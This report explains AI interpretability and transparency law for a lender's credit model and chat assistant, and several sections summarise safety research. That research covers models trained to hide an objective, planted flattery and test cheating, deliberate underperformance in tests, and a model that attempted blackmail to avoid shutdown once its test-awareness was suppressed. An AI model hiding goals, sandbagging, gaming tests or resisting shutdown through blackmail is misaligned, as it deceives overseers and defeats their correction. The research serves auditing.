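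Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

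Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant, and decides from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the chance that the user correctly answers "rises" in the worst case where it rises, and sensitivity the chance that they correctly answer "falls" in the worst case where it falls. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than these.

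The proof relies on the attribution also depending on how the model behaves far from the applicant. One can start with two models, one whose score rises with income near her and one whose score falls. Adjusting both models elsewhere can then give income the same attribution in each, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart. The proof requires models flexible enough for such adjustments, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose attributions do show the right direction once the user knows how the applicant compares with the average.

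Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether this worst case also occurs in neural networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range in each direction, and checked whether attributions predicted the effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The worst case therefore seems to be a fair guide to neural networks, though the experiments don't show how often SHAP misleads about other models, such as decision trees.

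Their remedy is to run the model many times on similar inputs and see what happens. Assume that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in an input. If a change within a distance δ can move the output by ε, then n random trials will detect this with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability above 90% when only one input changes. When ten inputs change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. Running that many trials is manageable for a small scoring model, and the results answer the applicant's question more directly than an attribution does.

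### How data scientists use these tools

An expert who understood all these limits could still use attributions well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists use interpretability tools well. They interviewed six data scientists to find common problems in their work, watched eleven try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP and a kind of generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input so people can read each input's effect from a chart. According to Jude's (2020) summary, the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Krishna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that data scientists don't understand these techniques well and can't use them effectively to find errors in models.

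A later study by Krishna and colleagues supports this. They showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose a version of SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned the explanation's match with their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because developers use explanations partly to discover unexpected model behavior, and someone who always picks the explanation that seems right will miss it.

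The paper also reports that 86% of responses (12 of 14) showed either a personal rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. Seven people had rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is far too small for a precise estimate, but given this result and the earlier study, it is unsafe to assume that the lender's developers will notice a misleading attribution.

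Whoever controls a model can also deliberately make its attributions misleading, so a regulator should not rely on attributions that only the lender can compute.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, thinks that the whole approach is mistaken for important decisions. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues roughly as follows:

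1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, a false account of its reasons can cause serious harm too.
2. A separate explanation of a black box can't match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.
3. People who rely on such explanations will therefore sometimes get a false account.
4. With well-structured data, such as credit or criminal records, developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
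5. Therefore, developers should use interpretable models for such decisions.

The second premise works well against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one, but less well against counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "We would have approved you with €5,000 less debt" can be exactly true even though it describes only a small part of the model's behaviour. Rudin could reply that a true statement may still leave out what matters most. The applicant learns about her debt, but neither she nor the lender learns that the model treats a good income as a warning sign.

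Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Krishna and colleagues say that complex models are often more accurate, but their own experiments on tabular data show little sign of this. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression was 84% accurate, the same as a neural network and slightly better than two models made of many decision trees. On German credit data, the four models ranged from 69% to 75%, with logistic regression at 74%, about two people behind the best model in a test set of 200 applicants. These datasets are small and old, and the researchers weren't trying to find the most accurate model, so a lender with millions of records might well gain more from complexity. But such a lender has the data to find out, and it seems fair to expect it to train both kinds of model and show how much accuracy it would lose by using the simpler one.

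Another reply is that people also misuse supposedly interpretable models. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which such models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes, and one of the two tools in Kaur and colleagues' study was an interpretable model. This evidence weakens any claim that an interpretable model is enough by itself. But a regulator who suspects a mistake in an interpretable model can at least look for it in the model itself, so the evidence doesn't favour black boxes.

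For the lender's scoring model, Rudin's conclusion is a good default, and the lender should have to justify departing from it. The argument is weak for the chat assistant, since nobody has an interpretable model that can hold a conversation as well. Explaining the assistant requires other methods, such as examining its internal activity. Applicants would still need explanations even if the scoring model were interpretable, because most of them can't work out from a formula why the lender refused them.

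### What the law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", yet the score it disclosed suggested her credit standing was very good.

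The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't require any particular technique. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible account that doesn't match what the system did.

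If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. EU countries can't replace this case-by-case decision with a rule, like the one Austria had, that trade secrets normally take priority.

The ruling is a binding interpretation of a law already in force. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court had already held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty just because a bank or phone company makes the final decision.

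Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, whether or not the decision was solely automated. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list as the basis for a decision that significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade association Leaseurope, so the right should eventually cover the lender's applicants.

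It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. In the proposal, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces, the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so an applicant could argue that her right began on the original date. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the lender could answer that the right does not yet cover any system. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

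In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the requirement that these must be the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that picked reasons by SHAP value would list the applicant's debt but omit her income, although income lowered her score further once the model knew her debt. It is debatable whether such a notice would be accurate enough, but the example shows why a lender can't treat an attribution as a list of legal reasons.

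The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) advised that the duty to give specific reasons applies equally to complex models, including technology that lenders don't understand well enough to meet their obligations, according to the law firm Venable (2023). The Bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but not the 2023 one, which is only weak evidence that the later circular still stands. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the Act or its rules, so American lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons whatever model they use.

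## Looking inside language models

SHAP can explain a credit score by dividing that single number among a few inputs. The lender's chat assistant instead writes an answer one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a 300-token answer is 300 outputs. Attributing one of them to the word "debt" in the applicant's question doesn't explain why the whole answer recommends paying off a credit card. Developers therefore also study the log of what the system did, the model's internal activity, and any reasoning the model writes out before answering.

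### When the assistant acts

Attribution to inputs is even less useful when a model can use tools. Suppose the lender lets the assistant open application files and book calls with staff. An applicant asks about her refusal, the assistant opens the file of someone with the same surname, and five steps later it books a call about the wrong loan. An attribution for the last step might correctly identify the loan number in the file as the source, but the mistake was opening that file in the first place.

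*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on an ordinary classification task and on *agents*, language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. On the classification task, the methods ranked the inputs consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On agents, SHAP and LIME could still show which kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but they couldn't reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

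Checking logs worked better. A second language model read the record of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and checked it against a list of requirements. The agent had lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This is a correlation, and the checking model can make mistakes, but the check gives developers a specific step to examine. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines a more ambitious goal, which is to rank everything earlier in a run by how much it contributed to a later action, but notes that researchers can't yet compare methods for this consistently.

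A log can show that the assistant opened the wrong file, but developers have to look inside the model to find out what in it caused the mistake.

### Probes

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and adds its output to them. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations* there, written below as a vector h. Most methods in this section assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors.

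A probe tests whether the activations contain information about a concept that the researcher has chosen. To build one for financial distress, the assistant's developers would:

1. collect messages from customers and label each one as showing distress or not
2. run the model on every message and record h at one layer
3. fit weights w and a constant b so that the formula below predicts the labels
4. check the predictions on messages not used for fitting.

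p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This is the same kind of logistic regression used for a simple credit score, but its inputs are activations instead of income and debts. It estimates the probability that the concept is present.

Probes take little computing power, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out two limits. Each probe measures only the concept that someone thought to look for, and it may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use. For example, a probe may well detect from the assistant's activations that a customer is distressed, even though this doesn't affect the answer.

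### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without anyone naming them in advance. It tries to split each activation into parts that have one meaning each. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. For example, a toy model with two neurons can represent three concepts as directions:

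| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1 | 0 |
| Anger | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 alone isn't enough to distinguish an angry message from a Spanish one. Even with both neurons, some ambiguity remains. The activation (−1, 1.74) could represent two units of anger, or one unit of loans, three of anger and one of Spanish. A sparse autoencoder favors the first combination because it uses fewer concepts.

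To build one for a real model, researchers record activations x on a very large amount of text. They train an encoder to turn each x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder to rebuild x from z:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions. Finally, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate each direction most and gives it a label. The result is a dictionary of *features*, which here means directions inside the model, not inputs as in feature attribution.

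Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

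The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These constrained versions scored 0.87 on a standard test of whether features are interpretable, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether editing a feature changes the model's output as intended, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The constrained versions could still learn with their other parts, so these results don't prove that autoencoders find nothing real. But good scores on these tests are not enough to show that a supplier's dictionary describes the model.

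### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder lists the features that are active but doesn't show how one leads to another. An attribution graph adds these connections for a single prompt. The researcher runs the model, records the active features at each layer, and estimates how much each earlier feature contributed to each later one. A simple estimate of the contribution of feature i to feature j is

zᵢ · ∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ

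which is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the rate at which the later one changes with it. After removing the weak connections, the researcher has a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the next token.

For the lender, such a graph might show that the word "refused" activated a feature for appeals, which made the assistant suggest a review. This would explain the answer much better than a list of important words. But the graph applies only to that prompt and token, and any mistake in the dictionary carries over into it. The connections are also estimates based on small changes, so removing a feature entirely may have a different effect from the one they predict.

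### Steering and causal checks

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. The researcher takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question, and subtracts the average activation for one kind from the average for the other. This gives a steering vector v. Adding it at some layer,

h → h + αv

pushes the model towards the first kind of answer, and α sets how hard. Subtracting v, or removing whatever part of h lies along it (*ablation*), does the opposite.

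Steering can be a way to control a model, but it is also the standard way to find out whether a direction matters. If a direction really carries a concept that the model uses, then changing it should change the output in a way that the researcher can predict beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran many such checks with a new tool called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations there affects the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

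J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of words.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens listed it in the middle layers. To test whether the model was using this concept, the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component and left the rest alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. Swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number did, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number, and that the swaps did not work merely because the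 "spider" direction contained a little of "eight".

Another test shows that a reading alone doesn't reveal whether a concept affects the model's answer. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The lens had listed "Spanish" about equally often in all three tasks, although the swap changed the answer in only the first two.

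The researchers also split each probe for an unspoken intermediate step, such as the spider, into a part that the J-lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. So a probe can be accurate mostly because of information that has little effect on the model's answer.

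Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed this work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with open weights, and he considers the core claims replicated. Some results did not replicate. On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks his questions may have been too easy and the failures may have come from his team's mistakes or the weaker model. How well the method works probably depends on the model, so a supplier should test it on the model it is selling.

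### The search for a hidden objective

A tool that can find the concept of a spider inside a model may still miss something the model was trained to conceal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model to cater to supposed biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to hide this objective from users. Four teams, with either black-box or white-box access, then examined the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

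The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective that nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence for the value of access to a model's internals, because the teams differed in their members as well as their access, and four teams are too few to separate the two effects. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. That result more directly supports looking inside models, although it concerns a different kind of deception.

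Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared with an older, simpler lens. Nanda was impressed because the original search had taken many researchers a while.

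This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and counted two words that fit it. Someone who didn't know it would have had to pick those words out of a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat". Nanda also warns that training a model on a narrow subject tends to make that subject show up everywhere in its activations. An objective that arose by accident during ordinary training might leave fainter traces.

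### Do internals beat simpler methods?

AuditBench compares the tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

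Every agent could chat with the model and set its instructions. The table shows how often it succeeded with different additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
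| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use model internals. Steering models towards honesty made the agent worse because the steered models often produced false admissions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. A regulator shouldn't treat such an admission as proof of misbehaviour.

White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour through written descriptions and used the weaker training against confessions. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points.

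One of the models expressed scepticism about AI rules whenever a specific law came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because features about regulation and criticism of governments prompted the agent to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 runs by forcing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper model. Another model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

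These results suggest that looking inside a model is not always the best way to find a problem. They are weaker evidence against the tools themselves, since part of the trouble was that the agent used them badly. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model or a human expert might learn more from the same readings. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. For the lender's supplier, it probably makes sense to start with varied prompts that are easy to run, then examine the model's internals in the cases that prompting doesn't explain.

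### Written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model produces this text token by token, just as it produces the answer, so the text is neither a record of internal activity nor an independent explanation, and it is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who also reviewed the J-lens work, cite an earlier finding that a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so.

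Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Nanda argues that a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps while producing one token. A hard task takes more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the calculation. On an easy task, the model can reach the answer without the text, so the text may play no part in producing it. The argument implies that larger models, which can do more per token, will need to write down less.

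One way to measure faithfulness is to plant a cue. The lender could ask the assistant 200 questions about whether an applicant should appeal, first without and then with a note that the branch manager is against it. Suppose that the note changes 60 answers and that the reasoning mentions it in 15 of these cases. The reasoning is then faithful about the note 25% of the time:

faithfulness = answers changed by the cue where the reasoning mentions it / all answers changed by the cue

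This figure applies only to that kind of cue. The lender should also repeat each question without the note a few times, because some answers change between runs anyway. Another test is to delete or alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing each stated intention with the logged action and the tool's response.

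A model's reasoning can be useful for supervision without being completely faithful, as long as someone who reads it can detect misbehaviour. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous one.

Changes in model design could make reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Methods for reading internals would then matter more, but Nanda warns that they might also work less well, because the activations of such models could gradually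 stop corresponding to words.

### What a regulator or an executive can conclude

A finding about a model's internals is most useful as a reason to run another test. Nanda expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour, less good at confirming them, and prone to false alarms. An executive should ask how often such a tool raises false alarms before paying for a monitor based on it. Suppose a probe for deceptive answers catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 20 of the assistant's 100,000 conversations are deceptive, the probe will flag 18 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. Someone has to read all the flagged conversations before the lender can act on any of them.

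A clean result is weak evidence too. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and an auditor with the same success rate and no false alarms finds nothing. Her estimate should fall only to about 8%:

(0.10 × 0.778) / (0.10 × 0.778 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

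The J-lens also describes only part of a language model's activations. According to Anthropic, that part isn't involved in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues accept that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass that part too.

A model's internals can, however, cast doubt on a good test result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 runs, but the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. Nanda objects that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing the words, which would itself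 change what it writes next. The reason for the change is therefore uncertain, but the 13 attempts show that the perfect score didn't guarantee good behaviour under other conditions.

A probe is of very little help in determining whether the lender treats groups lawfully. Detecting an applicant's ethnicity from the assistant's activations doesn't show that the assistant gives some groups worse advice. A causal check would show whether the information affects the answers, and comparing the answers given to many applicants would show how much it matters in practice.

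The lender's executives can't run these checks themselves because the supplier holds the weights. If the supplier says it has looked inside the assistant and found no sign of deception, they should ask which version it examined, since the finding applies only to that version. They should also ask what kinds of prompts it tested, how often its tool finds deliberately planted problems, and whether it changed the activations or only read them. Finally, they should ask whether ordinary prompting would have found the same things, since outsiders can repeat that kind of test without the supplier's help.

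## Model cards, system cards and technical files

The lender's executives get most of what they know about the rented assistant from its supplier's documents. A regulator with questions about the scoring model will start with the documents the lender wrote itself. Such documents differ in who writes them, who reads them and what they contain.

| Document | Author | Main readers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
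| Datasheet | Creators of a dataset | Developers who may use the data | Why and how they collected it, what is missing, suitable uses, who maintains it |
| Model card | Developers of a model | People deciding whether to use it | Intended uses, data, test results overall and by group, limitations |
| System card | Company releasing a model or product | Customers, researchers, the public | Tests of abilities and dangers, safeguards, outside testing |
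| Technical documentation (AI Act, Annex IV) | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | Design, data, tests, risk management, changes |
| Instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight |
| Model documentation (AI Act, Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Architecture, training, data, acceptable uses |

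Researchers first proposed datasheets and model cards. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they behave. One of its questions is whether anything is missing from the data. The lender's records of past loans leave out the applicants it refused, so they can't show whether those people would have repaid.

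*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) asks developers to break down test results by group, because an average can hide a group for which the model works badly. If a model misjudges 5% of 900 older applicants and 25% of 100 younger ones, its overall error rate is only 7%.

System cards have no agreed format, so their contents can shrink from one release to the next. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares two OpenAI cards. The GPT-4 card described how reviewers and automated systems enforced the company's usage policies, including through warnings, suspensions and bans. The card for the later o3 model included little about enforcement beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image.

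The AI Act sets minimum contents for the documents it requires. The lender built the scoring model for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer and has to write both the technical file and the instructions for its loan officers. If it had bought data or parts of the model, it would also need details from those suppliers. In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) warn that these details are often confidential, which raises questions of trust and liability between the companies.

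### What the authority, the deployer and the public receive

The table shows how the Act divides the information about a high-risk system such as the scoring model.

| Information | Authority | Deployer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Full description, with the version and its relation to earlier ones | Intended purpose | Intended purpose |
| Design | Architecture, main choices and the reasons for them | What staff need to interpret an output | Short description of the inputs and logic |
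| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Relevant information, where appropriate | As for the deployer |
| Accuracy | Signed test reports, including results for particular groups | Expected accuracy, with results for groups where appropriate | As for the deployer |
| Risks | The whole risk management system | Known circumstances that may lead to harm | As for the deployer |
| Human oversight | Assessment of what is necessary | The measures themselves | As for the deployer |
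| Changes | Changes over the system's lifetime | Changes planned in advance | As for the deployer |

The authority's column follows the European Commission's *Annex IV*, and the deployer's column follows its *Article 13*. The public column is fairly full because providers must register most high-risk systems in a public EU database and attach the instructions for use, with some exceptions, such as for law enforcement. A refused loan applicant could therefore read the same instructions as the lender's loan officers, but they would not explain her refusal.

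The authority sees the technical file only if it requests it. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance and keeps the file for ten years, and no official has to read it before the system goes into use. A lender could therefore run a badly documented model for years before anyone outside noticed.

Different rules apply to the language model behind the assistant. Article 53 requires its supplier to give the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, a description of the model's design, training, data, tests and energy use. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of required information, which depends on the model's size and risk. Companies that build on the model, such as the lender, get a shorter description that covers the model's acceptable uses, architecture, technical requirements and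 the type and origin of its training data. The public gets a summary of the training data.

Suppliers can comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide by independent experts. It includes a form that marks which entries are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. According to Wan and colleagues, the Code only encourages suppliers to consider publishing this information, because the Act gives it no power to demand more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards confidential disclosure in voluntary commitments and recent laws. That may be enough for a regulator, but a lender comparing suppliers before signing a contract can use only what they publish or agree to share.

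### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the documentation duties along with the other rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The duty to write technical documentation is otherwise unchanged. A system already in use on the start date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, so the lender may not need a technical file until it redesigns the scoring model. Waiting would be unwise, because developers will struggle to explain years later why they left out certain loans.

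The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Suppliers face penalties from 2 August 2026, according to Wan and colleagues, and Mondaq's list of postponements does not include these duties.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally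 within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Both laws may cover the assistant's supplier, but they concern disasters such as mass casualties, so the resulting reports are unlikely to help the lender find out whether the assistant misinforms applicants about refusals.

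### A card for the scoring model

A card can have an entry in every field and still be of little use. The lender's developers might fill in a short one as follows (the figures are invented for illustration).

| Entry | Would it change a decision? |
|---|---|
| **Purpose:** consumer loans of up to €20,000 | Yes. An executive who wants to use the model for business loans would need new tests first. |
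| **Method:** 300 decision trees | Not by itself. The developers already know this, and the executives can't do anything with it. |
| **Accuracy:** given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rates the defaulter as riskier 78% of the time | Not by itself. There is nothing to compare it with. |
| **Training data:** 180,000 loans from 2019 to 2023, none of them to refused applicants | Yes. Before accepting riskier applicants, an executive should ask for a small trial. |
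| **Conditions:** staff phoned every customer with old arrears during those years | Yes. The lender should not stop the calls without retraining the model. |
| **Results by age:** among past borrowers who repaid, it would have refused 17% of those under 25 and 9% of those over 30 | Yes. A regulator would have grounds to investigate, and the lender to look for the cause. |
| **Limitations:** the model may make mistakes | No. This is true of every model. |
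| **Version:** 3.2, in use since 4 May 2026 | Rarely, but a regulator needs it to match a refusal to the right model. |

A simple way to judge an entry is to ask whether a different answer would change what a reader does. If the two refusal rates by age were equal, the regulator would have less reason to investigate. But nobody outside the development team would do anything differently if the model had 200 trees instead of 300.

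Small additions can make a weak entry useful. If the developers add that a simple weighted sum would get 77% on the same test, an executive can decide whether one percentage point is worth using a model that nobody can interpret. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with vague entries in their index. Earlier editions gave companies credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation", so in the 2025 edition they instead ask which abilities the developer specifically trained for.

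### What developers fill in

The largest study of model cards suggests that developers often leave out the entries that matter most to the lender. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of them (about 43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

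The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers therefore usually described how they had trained a model but seldom how well it worked or where it failed. This makes sense if they were writing mainly for other developers, who can use training details to reproduce or adapt a model. The evaluation sections tended to give average results for a whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down.

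The study can't show how good the entries were. A keyword search may miss a limitation described in unusual words, and it counts an empty warning as a filled-in section. Automatic tools seem to have written about 85% of the environmental sections, which suggests that developers document more when it takes no effort. Automation works well for energy use, which a computer can measure, but no tool can detect that the lender's staff phoned customers in arrears.

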